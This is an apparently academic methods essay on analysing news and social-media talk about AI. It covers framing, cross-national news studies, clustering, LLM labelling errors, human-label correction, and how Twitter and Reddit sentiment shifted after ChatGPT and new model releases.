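Some researchers code units smaller or larger than frames. To study metaphors, an analyst marks words that have a more concrete meaning in other contexts, groups them by the subject they are borrowed from, and asks what each group implies. "Race", unlike "wave", implies rivals, a finishing line and a penalty for slowing down. The analyst also has to decide whether technical terms such as "neural network" count as metaphors, since few engineers still notice the comparison with a brain.

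Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, compared 836 English and 826 Spanish news articles, mostly from 2019 to 2024. They sorted the articles using topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and then read representative ones closely. Journalists writing about big data had favoured images from nature, such as a "data flood" or data as "the new oil". They described AI in terms of human intelligence and feeling, with systems that are "clever" or "sentient" and that "hallucinate". Business stories about AI also used images of racing and war. Paganoni and Becerra argue that the human comparisons make AI easier to relate to but hide how it works, and present it as something that acts by itself.

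The English articles focused on corporate competition, police surveillance and the rivalry between the United States and China, while the Spanish ones focused more on education and jobs. Part of this difference may come from how Paganoni and Becerra collected the articles. They took most of the English ones from Factiva but found the Spanish ones through the newspapers' own search engines, which favoured recent stories about AI and ChatGPT. Recent news in either language may have covered automation and job displacement more than older news did.

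A sociotechnical imaginary, a term from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, is a shared picture of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to bring about. A single sentence seldom captures the whole picture, so analysts look for promises that recur across many texts. They ask who will benefit, who is supposed to bring this future about, and what everyone must do in the meantime. One study that Sanguinetti summarises found that Chinese and Indian newspapers treated AI mainly as an economic opportunity and were confident about the future, while British newspapers expressed concern about its impact on individuals and the public. To call any of these views an imaginary, a researcher has to show that people share it. Newspapers alone are weak evidence of this, especially where the state owns them, and government plans and budgets would strengthen the case.

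### What earlier studies found

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched the more than three million articles that *The New York Times* published between 1986 and mid-2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found a little over 8,000 and paid three online workers to rate each one for optimism and mark specific hopes and fears. Throughout the period, optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The number of articles about AI rose sharply from late 2009, and the share expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s.

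The workers agreed 70% of the time on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic. If they called two texts optimistic for every one they called pessimistic, chance alone would produce 56% agreement, and kappa would be only about 0.3. Fast and Horvitz averaged the three ratings, which cancels out some of the disagreement, and random disagreement alone would not make optimistic texts outnumber pessimistic ones. But small year-to-year changes are not very reliable.

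For the specific hopes and fears, Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of the three workers must mark a paragraph before it counted. When they tested this on concerns about military uses of AI, requiring two votes removed every false alarm but missed 41% of the paragraphs that really expressed the concern. Requiring one vote missed none of the known paragraphs but was wrong about one time in five. They chose one vote because many of the concerns were rare. Loss of control, for example, came up only 231 times in thirty years. A trend can still be accurate despite these errors if workers made them at a similar rate throughout, which is likely here because the same pool of workers read the old and new paragraphs together.

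In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) analyzed 3,098 articles published from January 2010 to May 2021 in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. Software grouped the articles by vocabulary into 14 clusters, which they named after each cluster's most typical words. Two people then sorted 210 random articles by hand and matched the software 90% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that can handle more than two coders, was 0.82.

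Coverage of AI nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, peaked in 2018, and grew more critical over the decade. The governance cluster grew from 2 articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and 69% of its articles mentioned biased data, compared with only 11% in the cluster on technical development. Journalists thus raised the risk mostly when writing about AI in use, although they could also have raised it while the systems were still being built.

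Nguyen and Hekman called their clusters frames, but Graves-Sandriman makes the strong objection that the result is a list of topics. The healthcare cluster consists of articles that use words like "patient", "cancer" and "hospital". It would include both a story celebrating an AI system that finds tumours and a story about one that misses them in Black patients. These stories share a subject, but they define different problems, and only one of them calls for a remedy. The agreement score of 0.82 doesn't answer the objection, because it measures whether people and software sort articles into the same groups. The findings still show which topics journalists wrote about.

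Earlier researchers also disagreed about tone. Graves-Sandriman cites a study of US news from 2009 to 2018 in which coverage of AI became more negative, and a larger study of British and American news from 1980 to 2020 in which it became more positive. Both can be correct because they covered different newspapers and years and used different measures, but neither reliably shows how the tone of the media as a whole was changing.

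### Recent comparisons between countries

ChatGPT's launch changed the amount of AI coverage more clearly than the tone. Sanguinetti cites two studies in which the number of AI articles rose about sixfold between the six months before the launch and the six months after. Across the 55 studies in the review, coverage was mostly positive, speculative and focused on business, with industry figures as its main sources, though criticism grew as more people used the technology. Some researchers who looked at coverage of ChatGPT found alarm and distrust. Of the 55 studies, 23 covered only English-language media, and only four looked at pictures.

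Most of the current debate is about differences between regions. Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) compared news from twelve countries. As Sanguinetti summarises it, newspapers in the global North leaned negative and wrote about regulation, ethics and jobs, while those in the global South were more positive and presented AI as a solution in areas such as health. The researchers attributed this to journalistic culture, with Western media more concerned about individuals and privacy and Southeast Asian media about the community and development.

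Freie Universität Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2026) announces a study by Bárbara Mota that finds a similar contrast but explains it differently. Mota analysed 6,829 articles published between 2010 and 2024 in six newspapers in the North and six in the South. Adoption of AI is about twice as high in the North, and Mota argues that coverage differs because the regions are at different stages of adopting it. The study also dates AI's arrival in politics first to 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the use of Facebook data in elections, and then to the launch of ChatGPT. Coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold in the two years after that launch.

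Comparing news coverage by region can hide differences within each region. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage in six countries and found that they prioritised different AI risks, as did left-leaning and right-leaning outlets within the United States. The American outlets also wrote about those risks in politicised language. An average for "the North" therefore depends on which outlets a researcher includes.

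### Why a comparison corpus changes the conclusion

These contrasts don't show whether journalists in one region are gloomy about AI or gloomy in general. Piper and Pearman (2026) tried to separate the two in *The Many Morals of AI*. They searched twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East for articles from January 2022 to early September 2024 that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search returned 48,201 articles, many of which mentioned AI only in passing or not at all ("Air India" caused some of the false hits). They had a language model name three central topics for each article and kept the 8,924 that had AI among them. They then drew 1,000 of the rejected articles at random from each region to make a comparison corpus of 4,000.

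Two language models then coded every article, a method that has its own measurement problems. The models classified each article's sentiment as negative, neutral or positive, stated the moral of the story in one sentence, and reduced it to a few keywords. Piper and Pearman treated 13 of these keywords as cautionary, including "risk", "privacy" and "accountability". They treated ten others, such as "progress" and "opportunity", as signs that a story was about innovation.

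North American newspapers were more often negative about AI than newspapers in other regions, but the same was true of their coverage of other subjects. Of their articles about AI, 33.1% were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. In the comparison corpus of articles on other subjects, 40.8% of North American articles were negative, compared with 14.9% to 24.5% elsewhere. The gap was 18 to 20 percentage points for AI and 16 to 26 points for other subjects, so it needs no explanation specific to AI. A researcher with only the AI articles would find that North American coverage was negative more than twice as often, and might attribute this to a fear of AI.

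In the call-centre example, the coverage of factory closures served the same purpose. The analyst can compare the AI story with it to tell which features are specific to how the paper treats AI and which are the paper's usual habits. This matters most in comparisons between countries, because newspapers differ in so many habits that their coverage of almost any subject will differ.

Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles drew cautionary morals more often, by 15.1 percentage points. When they adjusted for sentiment, in effect comparing negative articles with negative ones and positive with positive, the gap fell to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn. They conclude that a broader pattern of negative news accounts for much of the caution and that a smaller regional difference remains.

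The sentiment adjustment is weaker evidence than the comparison corpus because the models rated how each story represents AI, not how negative the article is overall. For example, an article about a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice counts as negative because AI did harm, and its moral is caution for the same reason. Adjusting for sentiment therefore removes some of the concern about AI that the researchers wanted to measure and attributes it to a gloomy style of journalism. The remaining 5.0 points probably underestimate how much more cautious these newspapers are about AI specifically.

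The wording is also a problem in the comparison corpus, because it's hard to say how a story about an airline represents AI. A story with hardly any AI in it should be rated neutral, but the models rated 40.8% of the North American comparison articles negative, so they probably judged the general tone instead. If so, the 33.1% and the 40.8% measure slightly different things. The comparison articles also aren't a random sample of the news, because each had to contain "AI" somewhere. A better design would draw articles at random from everything each newspaper published and ask about the tone of the whole article, in the same words for both groups. I expect the main result would hold, because the regional gap is large in both corpora, but its size is uncertain.

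The choice of comparison also determines what a study can show. Graves-Sandriman compared generative AI with big data in the same national press, which made it possible to see what is peculiar to AI among new technologies. UK newspapers presented both as advanced, revolutionary and important, which suggests that journalists write this way about most new technologies. But words describing the technology as revolutionary appeared in 63.8% of the articles on generative AI and 32.1% of those on big data, and only generative AI was presented as human-like. To learn whether coverage changed with ChatGPT, a researcher would need a different comparison, such as the same newspapers' coverage of AI before November 2022.

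Piper and Pearman also use few newspapers to represent each region. "China" is the *South China Morning Post*, published in Hong Kong, and the state-owned *China Daily*. Both are in English and written partly for foreign readers. "North America" is three American papers and one Canadian one. The data end in September 2024, so they leave out the past two years of coverage.

### Coverage and public opinion

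Newspaper coverage can differ a good deal from what the public thinks. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports on research by Carma, a company that sells media monitoring. Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 in 500 outlets and surveyed 6,300 people in 19 markets. It rated 57% of the coverage positive and found that the media overstated public excitement in most markets. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive, while audiences cared more about safety. Carma has an interest in showing that coverage needs monitoring, but the prominence of executives fits what Sanguinetti found in the academic studies.

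Sanguinetti also found that very few researchers had linked coverage to public perception, though many thought it should be done. Fast and Horvitz used *The New York Times* as a proxy for public opinion because no other corpus went back as far. They found that fear of losing control of AI more than tripled in its coverage. This is good evidence of what the newspaper's journalists came to consider worth printing, but weaker evidence of what its readers feared.

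## Measuring talk at scale

Fast and Horvitz could pay people to rate every paragraph because *The New York Times* had printed only about 8,000 on AI in thirty years. Rahimzadeh and colleagues had 668,063 Reddit posts. At a minute per post, one person would need more than five years of full-time work to read them, so the researchers used software. Studies of this size mostly follow the same steps. Software turns each text into numbers and groups texts whose numbers are similar. A person or a language model names the groups, and a classifier then labels each text for theme, frame or stance. The analyst's choices at each step can change the findings.

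### From posts to clusters

An embedding model is a neural network trained to convert texts into lists of numbers, called vectors, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used one to convert each post in the AI companion forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI into 768 numbers, which act as the post's coordinates in a 768-dimensional space. Two posts about choosing a ring for an AI partner should be close together in that space even if they share few words.

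The method assumes that texts close together in this space are similar in the way the analyst cares about. Closeness often reflects subject better than feeling. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) cites research in which models of this type had trouble separating the two. A post mourning a retired chatbot may therefore end up beside a post mocking the mourners.

The analyst also decides what counts as one text. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used each post's title and body. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), which covers the same forum, used whole threads with their comments, so its clusters are groups of conversations. The choice also affects counts. *Quantifying the Sources of Instability in LLM-Based Stance Analysis of Public Discourse* (2026) processed videos of 41 speakers with two transcription methods, which produced 108,374 and 82,254 sentences.

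Next, an algorithm sorts the vectors into clusters. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried every number of clusters from 3 to 20 and measured how far posts lay from the centre of their cluster. More clusters always reduce this distance, so they chose six, the point after which an extra cluster reduced it much less. For *Large Language Lovers*, the researchers used an algorithm that finds dense regions and leaves out whatever lies between them. They tried many settings, shortlisted those that left out the fewest threads, and read the results before choosing. The chosen setting produced 20 clusters and left out 18.8% of the threads. The number of themes found in the same forum thus depends on the method, and both six and 20 are legitimate results.

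Many clustering algorithms also start from a random point, so the same data can yield different groups on a second run. Researchers measure the agreement between runs with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two runs group the texts identically and about 0 when they match no better than chance. *TriTopic* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports an index of about 0.72 for standard software.

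Older topic models use word counts and ignore word order. The best known, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each text as a mixture of topics. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of how QAnon conspiracy beliefs harm relationships, sorted 12,747 posts into 50 topics three times with each of three methods. BERTopic, a popular program that clusters embeddings, scored 0.87 for consistency between runs. A language model asked to invent and assign the topics scored 0.53, and LDA scored 0.14. Anyone who reports that talk about loss doubled after a chatbot update should therefore check that the result holds across several runs.

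Word-count models also work less well on short texts, because there are few words to count. On the brief survey answers used in *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026), the word-count model produced unclear topics with words such as "still" and "people", while BERTopic produced clear ones such as food, rent and debt.

The clusters then need names. Pataranutaporn and colleagues sent sample posts from each cluster to Claude Sonnet 4, asked for a title, a summary and a few keywords, and checked the answers themselves. This assumes that the sampled posts resemble the rest of the cluster. A name can also hide variety within a cluster. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) warns that one cluster may contain eyewitness reports, advice, emotional reactions and media commentary. Some clusters have no common theme, and *Technically Love* dropped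 one of 91 posts for that reason.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues split the 363,000 posts that mentioned a chatbot or its maker into 365 batches and had a language model propose concepts for each batch, each with a written rule for what belongs in it. They chose this method over topic models because topic models' results need so much interpretation afterwards. It gave 4,979 concepts, many of them near-duplicates, which they merged into 236. The written rules make it easier for outsiders to judge the categories. But to save computing, the researchers scored each post only against the concepts from its own batch. If a batch produced no concept of trust, its posts about trust couldn't be counted under that concept, so the study probably understates how common some concepts are.

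### Labelling every text

Clusters mostly show what people talk about. To find out how many posts are hostile to a chatbot or present it as a threat to jobs, the analyst has to label each one.

The oldest method is to count words from a list. *Large Language Lovers* measured emotion with a published list that scores words for pleasantness, intensity and sense of control. Word lists need little computing power, give the same answer every time, and let anyone see which words produced a score. But this method treats a word as having the same meaning everywhere, so "scarily good" may count as fear. A list also misses whatever its compilers didn't think of. *Quantifying the Sources of Instability* used a list developed for financial and political talk and found that it needed more of the phrases academics use to hedge, without which a cautious professor can be scored as certain.

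A second way is to have people label a few hundred texts and train a classifier to reproduce their labels. The analyst's choices then affect the results through the labeled examples.

The third method is to give a large language model a definition and a text and ask for a label. The model can handle negation and a good deal of irony, and it needs no training examples. The analyst chooses the model, the categories and the wording of the prompt. Even small instructions can affect the results. The prompt in *Quantifying the Sources of Instability* included an instruction to prefer "neutral" when uncertain, which presumably raised the neutral share. A prompt for labelling stance must also name the target. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit talk about data centres, reports that researchers increasingly do this.

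To check these labels, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had a second, smaller model repeat the work. Where a post could have several labels, the two models agreed on only about half of the labels that either assigned. Rahimzadeh and colleagues had three people label 150 posts and compared the model's labels with the majority's. The model scored 0.82 out of 1. Comparing the model with people is a better check, because two models can make the same mistake. But Rahimzadeh and colleagues compare companies, and 150 posts are too few to show whether the model errs more often on posts about one company's chatbot than another's.

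### A false difference between two forums

If a classifier makes more errors on one group's posts than another's, it can show a difference between the groups that doesn't exist. Suppose a researcher compares 10,000 posts about ChatGPT from a programmers' forum with 10,000 from a teachers' forum, and 20% of the posts in each are truly negative. The classifier catches 80% of the negative posts in both. It also wrongly flags 20% of the other posts on the programmers' forum, where people like to joke that ChatGPT has ruined their careers, and 10% of the other posts on the teachers' forum. It would therefore label 32% of the programmers' posts negative and 24% of the teachers'.

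| | Programmers | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Negative posts flagged | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Other posts | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | 1,600 | 800 |
| All flagged posts | 3,200 (32%) | 2,400 (24%) |

The researcher would report that programmers are more hostile to ChatGPT than teachers, by 32% to 24%. This eight-point gap is false, but the classifier's overall accuracy of 84% wouldn't reveal the error, and neither would a significance test. With this many posts, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.2 points, so the false gap would be statistically significant, and collecting more posts would make it appear even more certain.

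If the classifier had wrongly flagged 15% in both forums, it would have reported 28% for each. Both figures would be wrong, but they would correctly show no difference between the forums. Equal error rates still shrink real differences. With these rates, a true gap of ten points would appear as 6.5 points.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, showed that errors concentrated in one group can distort an estimate more than a larger number of random errors. They simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the risk of a side effect, with the true effect set at 1.0. A coder who mislabelled 15% of records at random produced an estimate of 0.62. Two other coders were right about 94% of the time. One mostly missed side effects among patients on the drug and produced an estimate of 0.37, while the other mostly missed them among everyone else and produced an estimate of 1.43.

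Yang and Wang had eight language models recode the texts of a published study, which had found that Russian state television mentions Russian officials more often with good economic news than with bad. The coding from two of the models led to the opposite conclusion.

### How often the choice of model changes the conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this problem in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including party manifestos, tweets and news, that already had human labels. They then had 18 language models, from very small ones to GPT-4o, label the same texts with five to seven differently worded prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

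The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses of the kind a social scientist might study, such as whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely to present content moderation as a problem. About half compared groups recorded in the original data, and the rest compared texts with and without some keyword. For each hypothesis they ran the same regression twice, once with human labels and once with a model's. They counted an error when the model's labels led to a significant difference where the human labels showed none, no significant difference where the human labels showed one, or a significant difference in the opposite direction. The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses with no true difference and one for hypotheses with a true difference.

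| Labels from | Found a false difference | Missed a true difference | Reversed a true difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (a very small model) | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The best models led to a wrong conclusion in almost a third of cases, and the smallest did hardly better than random labels. Between 4% and 16% of true differences came out reversed, depending on the model. Even when a model got the direction right, its estimate of the difference's size was off by 41% to 77% on average.

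The risk of a wrong conclusion depended heavily on the task. It was as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65%, for some models, for classifying ideology and frames. The high risk for frames is a problem for research on talk about AI, much of which studies them. High accuracy gave only partial protection, since labels that scored 93% on one task still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Results close to the threshold of statistical significance were the least reliable, with error rates near 70%. Prompt style explained almost none of the variation in risk, and all of Baumann and colleagues' predictors together explained only 15%, so a researcher can't easily tell in advance which analyses will go wrong.

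These figures apply to honest researchers who pick a reasonable model and prompt, but a dishonest researcher could try several combinations and report the most convenient result. Of the hypotheses with no true difference, 94.4% had at least one tested combination that produced a false one. Of those with a true difference, 98.1% had at least one combination that hid it, and 68.3% had at least one that reversed it. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

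The overall risk may overstate the problem somewhat. A conclusion counts as wrong if a result is just significant with human labels and just misses significance with a model's labels, though the two results may hardly differ. A second team of human coders would overturn some of the first team's conclusions in the same way. Cases where the effect reverses direction are harder to explain away. The models tested are also at least a year and a half old. Risk fell as models became more capable, so current ones probably do better, but the improvement was already slowing among the larger models.

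### Correcting with human labels

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of posts and use it to measure how far off the classifier is. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) sets out the simplest version, known as prediction-powered inference:

corrected share = classifier's share in the whole corpus + average of (human label − classifier's label) in the sample

A label is 1 if the post is negative and 0 if not. If people read 500 random posts from each of the two forums, and the samples happen to mirror the forums exactly, they might find 100 negative posts among the programmers' 500, while the classifier flagged 160. The average difference between the human and classifier labels is then −60 ÷ 500, or −12 percentage points, which corrects the classifier's estimate from 32% to 20%. If they also find 100 negative posts among the teachers' 500, while the classifier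 flagged 120, the difference is −4 points, which corrects the estimate from 24% to 20%. The corrected shares are equal, so the original gap between the forums came from the classifier's errors.

The false gap disappears only because each forum has its own sample. Suppose the researcher instead estimated a single false-positive rate of 15% for both forums and put it into the formula used earlier for machine-written posts. The programmers' share would come to (32 − 15) ÷ (80 − 15), or about 26%, and the teachers' to about 14%. The correction would widen the gap from 8 points to 12.

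The method is valid however inaccurate the model is, because it relies on how the researcher drew the sample and assumes nothing about the model's errors. However, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out, every study needs a new set of human labels.

A sample of 500 won't mirror its forum exactly, so the corrected share for the programmers has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 1.9 points. The 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of 1.8, because this classifier makes so many mistakes that correcting it adds more noise than its labels remove. A refined version of the correction gives the classifier's labels only partial weight. With the best weight here, 0.44, the standard error falls to 1.5, which would take about 680 human labels without the classifier. The 10,000 machine labels therefore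 reduce the standard error about as much as 180 more human labels would.

That arithmetic helps explain a surprising result from Baumann and colleagues. When they combined human and machine labels without correction, they found false differences in 30% to 38% of cases. Two refined corrections reduced that rate sharply, one of them to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses were less certain, so the rate of missed true differences rose by up to 60 percentage points. On average, the best strategy was to use 1,000 human labels and no machine labels, which cut the overall risk of error to about 20%.

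Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, are more optimistic about combining the two. They tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on three corpora that people had already labelled, and hid most of the human labels. They asked each model for the probability of every category, and fitted a small statistical model to predict the human label from those probabilities. For every model and corpus, their estimates were closer to the truth than estimates from the remaining human labels alone. On a corpus of protest events, for example, the typical error was 4.1 to 4.3 points, compared with 5.2 for human labels alone. Simply correcting single labels did no better than human labels alone on that corpus, as in the example of the programmers.

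Baumann and colleagues checked whether results were statistically significant, while Wang and Li measured how far estimates were from the truth, so both studies can be right. Wang and Li also found that uncorrected labels were sometimes the most accurate, with a typical error of 3.4 to 4.1 points on the protest corpus. But on a corpus of news sentences, one model's uncorrected probabilities were off by 16.8 points, compared with 12.4 for human labels alone. Without human labels, a researcher can't know how accurate uncorrected labels are on their own corpus.

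### Language models or people as coders

All these corrections use the human label as the truth, and researchers disagree about whether they should. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue for human interpretation in *Computational frame analysis revisited*. They studied 3,314 American news articles from the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of them read a sample and wrote a codebook with seven frames, such as public health failure and racial disparities. They each coded 100 articles, discussed their disagreements, and coded again. The team then scored the software against one coder's final labels. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

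| | Is the article about mpox? | Which frames does it contain? |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, before discussion | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Two people, after discussion | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa, a small trained language model | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Counting words worked better than Claude for the simple question of whether an article was about monkeypox, since an article that uses the word five times is usually about it. Word counts did badly at identifying frames, and people who had talked to each other did best. The researchers tried to give a model similar help through feedback and extra training, with little success.

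Software was also a poor substitute for researchers in writing the codebook. BERTopic produced word lists that overlapped with four of the researchers' seven frames. Llama, a language model, wrote 11 frames, which matched five of the seven. One was "global health cooperation", which sounds like the researchers' "global relations" but leaves out the isolationist side of the argument. When the same model coded the articles with each codebook, the labels differed.

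The comparison favours the human coders, though, because the second coder had spent hours negotiating with the person who wrote the answer key, and no model had. Before that discussion, the two people agreed with each other about as well as Claude later agreed with the key. Claude Sonnet 4 is also several generations behind the current models.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared human and model coding. They took one yes-or-no classification from each of 14 political science studies and coded 100 texts for each, without discussing them. They gave 13 models the same codebooks. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. The models also tended to disagree on the same texts as the people did, which suggests that the texts or the rules were ambiguous. When the researchers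 clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose among people and between people and models.

The two studies are fairly consistent. A good model applies a codebook about as well as a trained person working alone, and people who discuss their coding with each other do better. If they write down what they agreed, a model can probably use much of it. People still seem to be needed to decide what the frames are, at least until someone repeats that part of the test with current models.

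Coders can agree on a mistaken reading. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained coders and five models apply 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had exchanged with an AI system. The models agreed with the people much less than the people agreed with each other, which researchers would normally take as a sign of poor coding. But an education expert who compared pairs of codings, without knowing who had produced them, preferred the human one 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. For several codes, the expert rejected the human coders' shared reading in favour of the models'. Another expert might have chosen differently.

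A corrected share therefore estimates what these coders, using this codebook, would have found if they had read everything. People can also make uneven errors. If one person labels the programmers' posts and another the teachers', a difference between the coders will look like a difference between the forums, so each coder should label some posts from both.

Coders should also label their sample before they see the model's answers. In *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026) asked ten people to choose frames for ten news texts, then showed them a small model's choices and reasoning. The participants rated how sensible the reasoning was at 4.1 out of 5, and some reconsidered their own reading because of it. This can help researchers develop a codebook, but in a sample meant for correction it would shift the human labels towards the model's mistakes,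 and the formula would then correct too little.

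## Tracing perceptions on social platforms

If every post has a stance label, a researcher can plot the share of favourable posts week by week to see whether people seem to be warming to AI or cooling on it. The trend is hard to interpret because people on a platform decide for themselves when to post, whereas survey researchers choose whom to ask. The share of favourable posts can therefore fall because people changed their minds or because different people started posting.

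### The composition effect

Suppose that in December 80% of the people tweeting about a new chatbot are enthusiasts, and half of their tweets are positive. The other 20% are sceptics, and 10% of their tweets are positive. If everyone tweets equally often, the positive share of all tweets is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. By January more sceptics have joined and make up 60% of the people tweeting. Nobody has changed their mind, but the positive share has fallen to 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26% because of this composition effect.

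The same fall could have happened with no newcomers at all, if the enthusiasts had cooled:

| | Enthusiasts among speakers | Enthusiasts' tweets that are positive | Sceptics' tweets that are positive | All tweets that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 80% | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| January, if sceptics arrive | 40% | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| January, if enthusiasts cool | 80% | 30% | 10% | 26% |

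The chatbot's maker would want to know whether the chatbot reached new, more doubtful people in January or began losing its admirers. Collecting more tweets wouldn't help, since the average sentiment is the same in both cases. The researcher has to find people who tweeted in both months and compare each person's January tweets with their own December ones.

### ChatGPT's first two months on Twitter

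Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected tweets that mentioned ChatGPT from its launch on 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023, written by 1.6 million users. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to label the stance of each tweet, and its labels matched a researcher's on 87% of a test sample. It labelled 51% of the tweets neutral, 31% positive and 18% negative.

The researchers also used the model to infer users' occupations and countries from their profiles. They used O*NET, a US government database, to rate how much writing, programming and mathematics each occupation requires. For countries, they used the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for national cultures, which cover traits such as individualism. Only 23% of the tweets came from users whose profiles gave enough information to infer both occupation and country.

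Among those users, each extra level of mathematical skill in their occupation raised the odds of a positive rather than a neutral tweet by about 9%, while each extra level of writing skill lowered those odds by about 10%. Programming skill made no clear difference to stance, but programmers joined the conversation earlier and people in writing jobs slightly later. On 10 December, a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and writers, editors and art directors responded with a burst of negative tweets.

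Rauchfleisch and colleagues claim that the discussion became more negative because sceptics joined it, and their one piece of direct evidence is a regression. They averaged the stance of each user's tweets, on a scale from −1 (all negative) to +1 (all positive), and related this average to the day of the user's first tweet. After adjustment for occupation and country, people who started later scored lower, by roughly 0.06 to 0.1 over the two months. The gap is sizeable, given that the average tweet scored about 0.12.

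However, later starters would also score lower if everyone had become more negative over time. If all users thought alike and their stance fell from 0.2 at launch to 0.1 two months later, someone who tweeted throughout would average 0.15, while someone who started on the last day would average 0.1. The regression would then show the reported pattern even though newcomers were no more sceptical than existing users. Averaging also hides changes of mind, since an enthusiast who turned against ChatGPT in January would get a single middling score. The study did not measure change within the same users, so its central claim is plausible but untested.

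The user base changed, as only about 20% of users had joined in the first 12 days. But the characteristics that the researchers measured don't explain much of the shift toward negative views. A higher level of writing skill made a user only about 3% less likely to join at any given moment, which is too little to change the mix of occupations much. Users from individualistic countries joined earlier and were more negative, so the later arrivals from less individualistic countries should have made the average view less negative.

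Anyone with the tweets could settle the matter by taking the users who tweeted in both months and comparing each user's earlier tweets with their later ones. The result would apply only to people interested enough to keep tweeting, and would miss those who lost interest in ChatGPT and stopped.

### Reddit before and after a new model

Rahimzadeh and colleagues followed 20 Reddit forums about AI from October 2022 to December 2025. Of the posts about chatbots, 38% were negative and 20% were positive. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from about 27% to 46% over the three years, mostly as neutral posts became less common. Google's rose too, but less steeply. Anthropic's fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025, while its positive share rose from 20% to 35%.

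Posts about Anthropic's models were negative more often in the forums devoted to them (37%) than elsewhere (29%). The researchers checked this because 86% of the posts about these models came from r/ClaudeAI, and bias in its favor there could have produced Anthropic's good result.

For each new model, they then compared posts from before and after the release, leaving out posts that also mentioned a rival company's model. The window was 46 days on each side for OpenAI, 55 for Anthropic and 25 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

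| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share | Change in negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 5,149 | 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 (Anthropic) | 3,371 | 2,695 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2,695 | 2,206 | +4.0 | −7.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

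The researchers tracked themes as well as stance to find out what people were pleased or angry about. After GPT-5 replaced older models in ChatGPT, complaints about removed features and declining performance rose sharply. After Claude 4, posts about coding multiplied because Anthropic had made its coding tool Claude Code widely available at the same time. DeepSeek's new users mostly complained that they couldn't access the service, which kept failing under the demand.

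The themes people discuss can also change while their stance stays the same. After the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, the shares of positive and negative posts didn't change significantly, but the share of posts about a gap between expectation and reality rose by 19.4 points, the largest rise of any theme in the study. OpenAI had demonstrated voice and video features that most users couldn't yet use.

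These results describe how posts differed before and after a release, but they don't isolate its effect, because the study has no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. The gradual decline in sentiment towards OpenAI is too small to matter here, adding less than one point between the midpoints of consecutive 46-day windows. Sudden events matter more, such as the performance bug that Anthropic acknowledged in late August 2025, which accounted for much of the negative reaction to Claude 4.1. The bug fell inside the window, so the comparison counts complaints about it as part of the reaction to the release.

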